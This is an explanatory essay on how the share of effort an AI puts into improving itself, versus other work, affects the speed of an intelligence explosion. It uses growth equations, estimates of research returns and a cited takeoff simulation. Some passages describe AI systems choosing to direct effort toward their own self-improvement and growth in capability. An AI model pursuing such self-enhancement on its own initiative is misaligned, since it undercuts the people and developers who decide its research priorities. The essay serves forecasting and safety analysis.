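# How an AI's division of effort between self-improvement and other work affects the speed of an intelligence explosion

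## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so fast that its capabilities pass far beyond the human level. Estimates for the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, range from minutes to centuries. An AI that can do research could work on improving AI or on something else, such as writing software for paying customers. How it divides its effort (its labour and the computing power and money that go with it) may help determine the speed of the takeoff. The share of effort, written θ (theta), is the fraction that goes into improving AI, and all other work is called other pursuits.

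### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (which later writers usually date to 1965), Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

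A machine able to design its successor might spend most of its time on other work, and the successor might be only slightly better. I. J. Good inferred from that ability alone that an intelligence explosion would follow.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI's capacity for thought grows when it puts thought into better algorithms or faster computers, then reinvests the added capacity in the same way. He called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes.

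Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI on this pattern. With k below 1, each further gain requires exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement peters out. With k slightly above 1, AI grows as the world economy has, at a fairly steady exponential rate. With k far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

He added that he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison does mislead in one respect when applied to the division of effort. Fermi controlled his pile with cadmium, which removes neutrons by absorbing them and can stop the chain reaction. Diverting an AI's effort to other work only slows self-improvement, because an AI that spends a year serving customers loses a year of research but keeps the abilities it had.

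Yudkowsky also set aside agents that do not want to grow as fast as they can, because if even the fastest possible growth is slow, nobody needs to design an AI that holds itself back. The question of how an AI divides its effort includes these agents, so θ can be less than 1.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), offered a simple equation in which θ has a place:

> rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

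Optimization power is the effort that people and machines apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines it as the inverse of how responsive the system is to that effort. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to Bostrom's chapter, says the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to forecast anything until someone specifies both terms. Bostrom did not rely on it heavily. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, quotes his remark that his equations are "intended for illustration only".

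The division of effort affects the numerator, optimization power. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, Benthall (2017) writes this as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the work the system does on itself, and β is the work outsiders do on it. A lower θ means a lower α. Suppose outsiders supply 20 units of effort a year and the system could supply 80. If the system puts all its effort into self-improvement, the numerator is 100. If it puts in a quarter, the numerator is 20 + 20 = 40, and improvement runs at two fifths of the pace. If outsiders instead supply 80 units and the system could supply 20, the same decision lowers the numerator only from 100 to 85. So the system's choice matters much less before the crossover, Bostrom's term for the point after which improvement comes mainly from the system's own work.

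### Where the effort can go

The denominator, recalcitrance, also matters because some things are easier to improve than others. In Grace's summary, Bostrom found the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge, but thought it could be very low if only one key insight were missing. He thought the recalcitrance of hardware could be low too, since a project can buy more machines.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work that directly improve AI. The first is software, which covers algorithms, training data and the model's design, or architecture. For example, an AI might find a training method that produces an equally capable model with half the computing power. The second is chip design, where an AI might do the engineering that Nvidia's staff do now, so that existing factories produce faster chips. The third is chip production, in which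 AI-run robots mine the raw materials and build and operate new factories.

An AI can also help itself indirectly. In Yudkowsky's example, a system earns money and buys more server time. This gives it more computing power, which it can use for research, even though it has not improved any algorithm or chip.

Whether an AI's work helps to improve later AIs depends on both the task and what happens to the proceeds. An AI that tutors schoolchildren for free helps them but does not make the next AI any better. If the parents pay and the company spends the fees on chips, the same lessons count as work that earns resources. Work can also contribute through data. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, that developers can train the next model on what the current one produces, including its proofs,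 its software tools and its exchanges with users. On that view, much ordinary service contributes something to AI development, if only as a by-product.

### Three meanings of speed

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. This classification doesn't distinguish between three meanings of "faster" that a choice about effort can affect separately. AI may reach some level at an earlier date, it may be growing at a higher rate when it is at that level, or its growth may accelerate, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

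In an invented example, three identical systems divide their effort differently, and nobody else is working to improve them. The first puts all its effort into self-improvement. It takes 12 months to double its capability, then 6 months for the next doubling, then 3, then 1.5. The second spends a year on work that does nothing to improve its capability, then puts all its effort into self-improvement. The third puts half its effort into self-improvement throughout, which we assume halves its pace.

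| Capability (start = 1) | All effort from the start | All effort after a year's delay | Half effort throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | month 12 | month 24 | month 24 |
| 4 | month 18 | month 30 | month 36 |
| 8 | month 21 | month 33 | month 42 |
| 16 | month 22.5 | month 34.5 | month 45 |

The one-year delay makes every date a year later and changes nothing else. Going from 8 to 16 still takes six weeks, and growth accelerates in the same way. Permanently halving the effort makes every doubling take twice as long, so the growth rate at each level is lower and the dates are later, though growth still accelerates.

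The two systems grow in the same way, one a year behind the other, but comparing them on the same day can hide this. In month 22, the system that started at once is doubling in about six weeks, while the delayed one has not finished its first doubling. The year's delay may matter enormously to a rival company or a government, but it changes only when the growth happens.

Whether growth accelerates depends on the returns to research. Forethought's test is whether doubling the inputs to a feedback loop more than doubles its output. If it does, the next doubling comes sooner because the loop has more than twice as much to draw on. Such growth is hyperbolic, and in theory it reaches infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend any real growth curve into an S-shape long before that.

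Benthall's sceptical argument supports the same point. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, because the easy discoveries are made first, growth approaches a straight line. Benthall's criticism that Bostrom overlooked rising recalcitrance is unfair, because Bostrom expected diminishing returns on several routes to greater intelligence, and MIRI quotes him saying that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of computing, "if not sooner". But Benthall's algebra is correct, and in both of his cases a larger fixed share of effort makes growth faster without changing its shape.

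A choice about how to divide effort can look like acceleration or cause it. A sudden rise in θ gives a one-off jump in pace, which can be mistaken for the start of an explosion and may then fade. Forethought describes the same pattern when AI first takes over a line of research. Moving effort between kinds of work, such as chips and algorithms, could cause sustained acceleration, because returns may be high enough to sustain it in one but not the other.

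### Who divides the effort

Earlier writers mostly pictured the AI itself choosing how to divide its effort. In Yudkowsky's account, a rational agency, which may be one machine or a well-coordinated group, invests in the improvements it expects to bring the highest return. Benthall attributes to Bostrom the view that any intelligent system will come to want more intelligence, because intelligence helps with nearly every other goal. On this view, the AI's goals determine θ, the division of its effort.

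In 2026, companies decide how to divide their AI systems' effort between self-improvement and other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI developer giving its own systems a growing share of its development work, though none of them can yet design its successor unaided. According to *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in late November 2026, AI systems in some projects now propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Covering only disclosed systems is a real limitation, since they also found that the leading developers do not systematically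 report how much computing power they give to experiments that AI directs.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that these companies will have AI workforces of hundreds of thousands whose only objective is to make themselves smarter. That may turn out to be true of the research departments, but θ would still be less than 1 for each company as a whole, because it also runs its models for customers and has to divide its chips between research and customer use.

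A given division of effort affects growth in the same way whether an AI or a company chooses it, but their reasons for choosing it differ. Predicting the choice requires knowing the AI's goals if the AI decides, or looking at the company's customers, investors and rivals if the company does.

### The claim as an argument

The claim that an early division of effort does much to set the speed of an intelligence explosion rests on four premises:

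1. More effort on improving AI raises the pace of improvement.
2. Different uses of effort return different amounts.
3. The choice among them is open.
4. Early choices weigh more than later ones.

Grace looked at one case to see whether more effort speeds up progress. Funding for renewable energy in the OECD countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between that funding and several measures of technical progress. This is weak evidence because it covers only one technology and one stream of funding, but it suggests that research may be held up by something extra effort doesn't supply. Grace also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes to limit what faster thinking can achieve.

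Benthall gives a reason to think that it matters which kind of work an AI puts its effort into. He treats intelligence as skill at prediction and argues that a system working only on its own algorithms must hit a ceiling, because no calculation can be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the hardware allows. After that, the system could improve only through better hardware and new data. The ceiling is real, but he does not estimate how far below it present systems are, and an intelligence explosion could happen before they reach it.

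The question assumes that the division of effort, θ, is open to choice, but Yudkowsky's account of rational agency gives some reason to doubt this. If every AI, or every company under competition, would settle on the same division, θ could greatly affect the speed of a takeoff without explaining any of the difference in speed between possible takeoffs.

The premise that early effort matters more than later effort is the least secure. In the table, a year of other work at the very start delays every later level by one year, and a year's pause at level 8 would delay level 16 by the same amount. An early pause also forgoes less research, because the system is weaker then. The usual argument for the premise is that gains compound, since an early improvement makes all later research more productive. To show that early choices matter more, however, one would have to identify some effect of a late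 start other than the delay itself.

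## A simple model of how much effort goes in, and when

Growth economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into technical progress. Below, we add a variable, θ, for the share of its effort that an AI puts into self-improvement. We then calculate how much a lower share slows a takeoff, and whether a year of low effort causes more delay if it comes early.

### The growth equation

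Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, makes the growth rate of a technology depend on how much research effort goes in and on how advanced the technology already is. For software, whose level we call S and set to 1 at the start, the equation is:

> growth rate of S = a × (research effort)^λ × S^(−β)

The constant a sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how well research runs in parallel. Doubling the effort makes research twice as fast at λ = 1 but only 41% faster at λ = 0.5, because people or AIs working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta), which is unrelated to the β in Benthall's formula, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of S cuts the growth from a given effort by 24%. Part of Jones's evidence that β is above zero is that in the US, the number of researchers has grown considerably since the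 1930s while productivity growth has held steady or declined.

In AI, unlike in most fields, better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips never changes. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research labour from the same chips, so research effort equals θ × S. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same set-up without the θ. Epoch cautions that this set-up overstates the case for an explosion if progress also depends on experiments that need just as much computing power when software improves.

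Putting θS into the equation, and multiplying both sides by S, gives:

> dS/dt = a·(θS)^λ·S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is how fast S is rising. The growth rate, (dS/dt)/S, is a·θ^λ·S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S doubles the AI workforce, which speeds research up, but also makes the next improvement harder to find, which slows it down. The first effect is stronger, and the growth rate rises as S grows, if λ exceeds β, meaning that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

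With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic and S reaches infinity in the equation on a finite date. With r equal to 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. With r below 1, S keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives world population as a historical case of r above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion, because a larger population had more people to farm and to think of better ways of farming.

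The table starts all three cases at the same growth rate, with full effort and λ = 0.5. Only β differs.

| | r = 1.25 (β = 0.4) | r = 1 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.83 (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | the same | 7% longer |
| S after 3 months | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| S after 1 year | 1,024 | 148 | 58 |
| S after 2 years | infinite | about 22,000 | 1,024 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first few months, so rapid early growth is weak evidence that an explosion will follow. Estimates of r for real software fall on both sides of 1.

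We chose the constant a so that the first case reaches infinity after exactly two years, which requires S to double in the first seven weeks. Recent progress is much slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that starting pace, with the same λ and β, the explosion would take about nine years. A two-year explosion therefore assumes that automation has already made research four to five times faster.

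### What the share of effort changes

The share of effort does not affect which of the three cases applies, because r depends only on λ and β. In the equation, θ^λ multiplies the constant a, and Epoch notes that a constant of this kind changes the quantities but not the type of growth. This is why the half-effort system in the earlier three-system example was slower at every level but still accelerated.

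Putting a share θ of effort into self-improvement multiplies the pace at every level by θ^λ. With λ = 0.5, a system that puts half its effort into self-improvement runs at 71% of full pace and takes 41% longer to reach any level. In the two-year example, the explosion then comes after 2.83 years. If the system puts in a quarter of its effort, it runs at half pace and the explosion comes after four years. If it puts in a tenth, the explosion comes after 6.3 years.

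These delays are fairly mild because λ is low. If λ were 1, as the earlier example in effect assumed, the same three shares would put the explosion at 4, 8 and 20 years. So the division of effort matters a great deal only if research runs well in parallel. If AI researchers mostly get in each other's way, a tenth of the effort achieves nearly a third of what all of it would.

The lasting effect of a lower share depends on r. If r is above 1, the explosion comes later. If r equals 1, the growth rate is permanently lower. If r is below 1, the growth rates of a half-effort system and a full-effort system gradually converge, but the half-effort system stays behind. In the table's r = 0.83 case, the half-effort system eventually has about one thirty-second of the full-effort system's level at any given time.

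Jones finds something similar for whole economies, where the researchers are people. A country that moves more of its population into research ends up richer, but its long-run growth rate still depends on population growth. The added income can take decades to arrive. US income per person has grown 2% a year since the 1950s, and by his rough accounting, a rising share of people in research contributed about 0.7 percentage points of that. The share can't keep rising indefinitely because it can't exceed 1, and the same limit applies to θ.

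### Why an early month counts the same as a late one

So far θ has stayed constant. To see what happens when it varies, write the equation as dS/dt = θ^λ·F(S), where F(S) collects everything that depends on the software level. Dividing by F(S) and adding up over time gives:

> ∫ dS/F(S) = ∫ θ^λ dt

The left side runs from the starting level to the target level, and it equals the fixed amount of time the system would need to get there at full effort. The right side is a running total. With λ = 0.5, each month at full effort adds 1, each month at half effort adds 0.71, and each month of other work adds nothing. The system reaches the target when the total equals the left side. The order of the months doesn't affect the total, so a month of effort at the start counts as much as a month of the same effort later.

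The result holds for any shape of F(S) that stays positive, so it still holds if r falls as software approaches its limits, or if progress comes in spurts, as Cunningham and colleagues think likely. It requires λ to stay constant. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on slowing AI development to limit its dangers, uses an equation that separates in the same way. In its benchmark case, a laboratory that pauses and then resumes follows its old path, delayed by the length of the pause.

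The next table applies this to the two-year example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

| Share of effort | S after 1 year | Explosion after |
|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 1,024 | 2.00 years |
| Half throughout | 78 | 2.83 years |
| Half in year 1, then full | 78 | 2.29 years |
| Half in year 2, otherwise full | 1,024 | 2.29 years |
| Full and none in alternate months | 18 | 3.92 years |

Halving the effort for a year delays the explosion by three and a half months, whether the halving comes in the first year or the second. The gap after one year, 78 against 1,024, takes only three and a half months of full effort to close.

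Contrary to common intuition, early effort matters no more than later effort in this model, even though its gains have longer to compound. At full effort, S rises by about 0.5 in the first month and by 564 in the twelfth. The later gain is about a thousand times larger, which exactly offsets its having less time to compound.

When an AI spends a year on other work instead of self-improvement, the effect is like a year in which a savings account pays no interest. The final balance is lower by the same amount whichever year it is. The intuition that early effort matters more probably comes from deposits, since £100 deposited early ends up worth more than £100 deposited late. But a deposit is a fixed sum from outside the account, while an AI's research effort is a fraction of what the AI can already do, so it grows as the AI improves.

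The intuition does hold for a fixed quantity of work. At full effort the system does more than 500 times as much research in the twelfth month as in the first, yet losing either month causes the same delay. An hour of AI labour is therefore worth far more to self-improvement early on. If the system has a fixed backlog of other work, such as software for customers, the intelligence explosion will come sooner if it leaves that work until later, when the backlog will take up a much smaller part of its time.

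Spreading the effort evenly brings the explosion sooner, though the order of the months doesn't matter. The last row of the table has the same average share as half effort throughout, but the explosion comes more than a year later. Because λ is below 1 here, a month at full effort achieves only 1.41 times as much as a month at half effort, which doesn't make up for a month with no effort. A company that wants to both serve customers and improve its AI would do better to split its AI workforce steadily between the two than to switch all of it back and forth. If λ were 1, the two schedules would work equally well.

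### What breaks the equality

The equal weight of early and late months depends on conditions that the real world doesn't fully meet.

The model's most obvious simplification is that AI does all the research. Before the crossover, when people still do most of it, how much of its effort the AI puts into self-improvement matters much less than it does afterward.

The model also assumes that the stock of chips is fixed. If other companies keep making chips better and cheaper, a given share of effort achieves more later on. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory's computing power quadruples each year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original schedule one year behind, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If computing power grew that fast in the two-year example, the explosion would come after 15 months. Halving the effort in the first six months would delay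 it by 26 days, and halving it in the next six would delay it by 37. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, showed that, for the same reason, a big enough calculation finishes sooner if the researchers wait before buying the computer. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, waiting gives an earlier result for any job that would take today's machine more than about 26 months.

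Long lead times, by contrast, are a reason to put effort in early. A new chip factory takes years to build and adds nothing until it opens. In the two-year example, a factory that takes three years to build would open too late to help.

The equation also treats all other work as useless for self-improvement, which is wrong if that work earns money for chips. Chips bought early contribute to research in every later month, so early earnings count for more than late ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within single companies, though outside investors still pay for most of the laboratories' spending. Such earnings can change which of the three cases applies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh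 diminishing returns. A system with r a little below 1 might therefore slow down if it did only software research, but accelerate if it also earned money for chips. The timing is harder to work out in this case because computing power needs its own equation, and the LessWrong forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* notes that no exact formula solves the combined system.

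Finally, when a system has rivals, the timing of any reduction in effort matters even if the explosion date stays the same. Suppose a competitor starts three months later with an identical system and works at full effort throughout. The first system keeps its lead for about 10 months if it halves its effort in the first year, compared with about 22 months if it does so in the second year instead. Gan's limit on delay applies at every level of capability because a rival may overtake a laboratory that falls behind early, even if the laboratory catches up later.

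## What work on algorithms and architecture returns

The growth equation treats software as a single quantity, but several kinds of work improve it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, counts all of them as software research. They include designing new architectures, improving training data, and changing parts of the training method, such as the rule that adjusts a model's internal settings after each batch of examples. They also include getting more out of a finished model by fine-tuning it (training it briefly for a particular role), writing better prompts, or building scaffolding, which is ordinary software that lets the model use tools or work with copies of itself.

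Work on algorithms and architecture can make a model more efficient, able to do the same things with less computing power, or more capable, able to do things it could not do before. A company can partly trade one for the other. If a new method halves the cost of training, the company can train the same model for half the money or a larger model for the original price. Developers usually prefer the larger model, according to Forethought.

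Efficiency is easier to measure. Researchers pick a level of performance and track how much computing power it takes to train a model that reaches it. The error bars on published estimates range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold gain per year, mainly because good data are scarce. Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true gain is between twofold and 50-fold. The threefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues use is close to older estimates that cover only the main training run.

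### Where the gains came from

If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would be a million times higher after six years. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, yet the two have broadly similar designs and both are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI's essay expresses doubt that a steady stream of new algorithms could account for such a large factor, and offers two other explanations.

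Better data is one source of improvement in AI models. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web text, but now they process the text heavily, generate much of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training computation, though that figure excludes the computation used to train BERT. Better data would also explain why models recently improved during a year in which training runs grew little.

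The other explanation is that a few changes pay off mainly at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed refinements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most refinements saved less than half the computation, and the savings overlapped, so the combined gain was little more than a third of what multiplying the individual gains would predict.

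They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the large training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. (Epoch's essay quotes more than 20,000-fold, a figure the paper's revised version has since lowered.) The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes made up 88% of the total.

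Earlier work attributed much less of the progress to architecture. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the transformer with a sevenfold saving, or about 20% of nine years of gains. The newer figures put its share at about 72%. But they are fragile, because the largest test model had 29 million parameters and the researchers had to extend their trends across five powers of ten to reach the computing power of 2023. Their experiments also did not test improvements in data.

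If the result holds, an AI that studied architecture on little hardware would make slower progress than the yearly averages suggest. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The AI would also find it harder to recognise the best ideas, because small tests would show only a fraction of their value. It could partly solve this by training small models of several sizes and comparing the trends, which is how the researchers detected the transformer's advantage. But it would still need a large training run to get the full gain.

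The gains from better data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI's essay raises the possibility that better practice environments, in which models learn by trial and error, could drive an explosion on their own. An AI with few chips would therefore probably gain more from working on data and fine-tuning than on new architectures.

### Does growing difficulty rule out an explosion?

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research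 on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and labour into them.

Replacing human researchers with AI would not make new ideas easier to find, since the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. Thorstad adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

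He is right that ideas get harder to find, but the growth equation already includes this, as β. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. In one version, the first doubling of efficiency requires 2 papers, the next 6 and the next 18. Each doubling also doubles the number of AIs that fit on the same chips, but the number of papers needed triples, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other version, the doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. The workforce now grows faster than the difficulty, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. The returns to research, r, are about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

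Thorstad's own example of chips can be used against him. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Although research became much harder, each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of the technology.

Thorstad's argument that rapid growth must also be sustained is harder to answer. A 1960 model projected that world population, the earlier example of r above 1, would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even if r for software is above 1 today, it may not stay there as software approaches its limits.

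### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of its own research, so researchers estimate r from the work of people. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the benefit of the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The growth equation then implies:

> r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort over the same period

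*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r from two growth rates. The research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the amount of work that a given budget for running models buys has grown about 2.5-fold a year. These rates are almost equal, so r is 1.07.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates cover five fields. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change. For each of the other four fields, Epoch had only one average growth rate, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds an estimate for language models, using the number of papers.

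| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Authors | 1.1 | includes 1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.6 | includes 1 |
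| Training language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions are compatible) | Authors | 3.5 | includes 1 |

All of these estimates are well above the figure for the US economy, which Epoch AI puts at 0.25 to 0.32. But only one range is entirely above 1, and the field with the best data has a central estimate below 1.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it for a future in which AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to account for fine-tuning and similar work. They lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would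 no longer have the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes possible. They also expect returns to worsen by 2030, which leaves 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The result is close to 1.4 only because several large adjustments, most of them informed guesses, happen to cancel out.

### How weak the evidence is

The measures of effort miss much relevant work. Ho and Whitfill's count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that inspired the residual connections used in transformers. Counting only a company's own staff leaves out the universities whose ideas the company uses. Universities have probably grown more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

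The measures of progress are no more reliable. Dividing Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year by the growth in company staff gives an r from 0.8 to 4.5, before allowing for doubt about the staff figures. If much of the measured gain came from applying a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, research contributed less to it and the true r is lower. The essay reports that weighing both corrections led its author to think an explosion less likely than before.

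Many of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The growth equation depends on how much compute it takes to run a finished model, but the computer vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much practice a model needs. These kinds of efficiency don't necessarily improve at the same pace as the efficiency of running a model.

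Tadepalli measures running costs more directly and separates them from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, an explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Without gains in capability, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up the research. Extending capability alone spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulated cases. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them. This suggests that research on making models cheaper to run may do more to sustain an explosion than research on extending what they can do, although his model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

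### A simulated software explosion

The simulation by Davidson and Houlden begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the stock of chips stays fixed and only software improves. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible.

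The paper first estimates how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Researchers it cites gave answers that imply a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. The paper uses a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so the median case starts with a doubling every 11 days.

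The second input is r, which has the median of 1.2 and the range given above. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, estimated at 6 to 16 powers of ten. The estimate comes from comparing AI training with human learning, which may use a ten-thousandth as much computation, and then guessing how far a better-designed learner could surpass the brain. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches these limits. If r starts at its median, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, measured in doublings, and progress then begins to slow.

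The fourth input, like λ, determines how much faster research goes when the number of AI researchers doubles. In the median case, research goes only 23% faster, partly because the researchers share a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
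| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Assuming that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power, fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvements. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to about 32%, probably because that variant starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

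Forethought has little confidence in its exact figures. Epoch AI's essay is more sceptical, with an estimate of about a 15% chance that software will progress by five powers of ten in a year. Forethought equates ten years of AI progress with ten powers of ten, so its 20% chance is for a much larger jump.

Software can improve a great deal within a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In an example from Forethought's earlier paper, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times better within a year.

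### What the share of effort changes in the simulation

The share of effort, θ, changes the pace of research but not r, as in the growth equation. Of the simulation's four inputs, it affects only the initial speed-up. According to Forethought, halving the initial speed makes the whole explosion take twice as long.

The table applies this to the median speed-up of 8. In the middle column, the company diverts AI workers but keeps all its experimental chips in research. In the last column, it diverts the same fraction of both.

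| Share of effort in research | Speed-up if only AI labour is diverted | Speed-up if chips for experiments are diverted too |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Half | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| A quarter | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| A tenth | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With a tenth of the AI labour, research would run at half its full speed. This slowdown matters because fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. The median case starts above that pace with all the AI labour and well below it with a tenth. With r at 1.2, progress would then accelerate too little to bring the average up to the required pace.

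Moving researchers between kinds of software work, for example from architecture to data, might raise r itself if their returns differ. The simulation cannot test this, because it treats all software research as one activity.

### Limits on working in parallel

In both the growth equation and the simulation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds research up by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

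AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs at once without shortening each run. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any given time, this technology sets a limit beyond which more research labour adds nothing.

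The effect on an explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the AI workforce, the explosion is unaffected. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not estimate how long the delay might be, and notes that researchers have barely studied the question.

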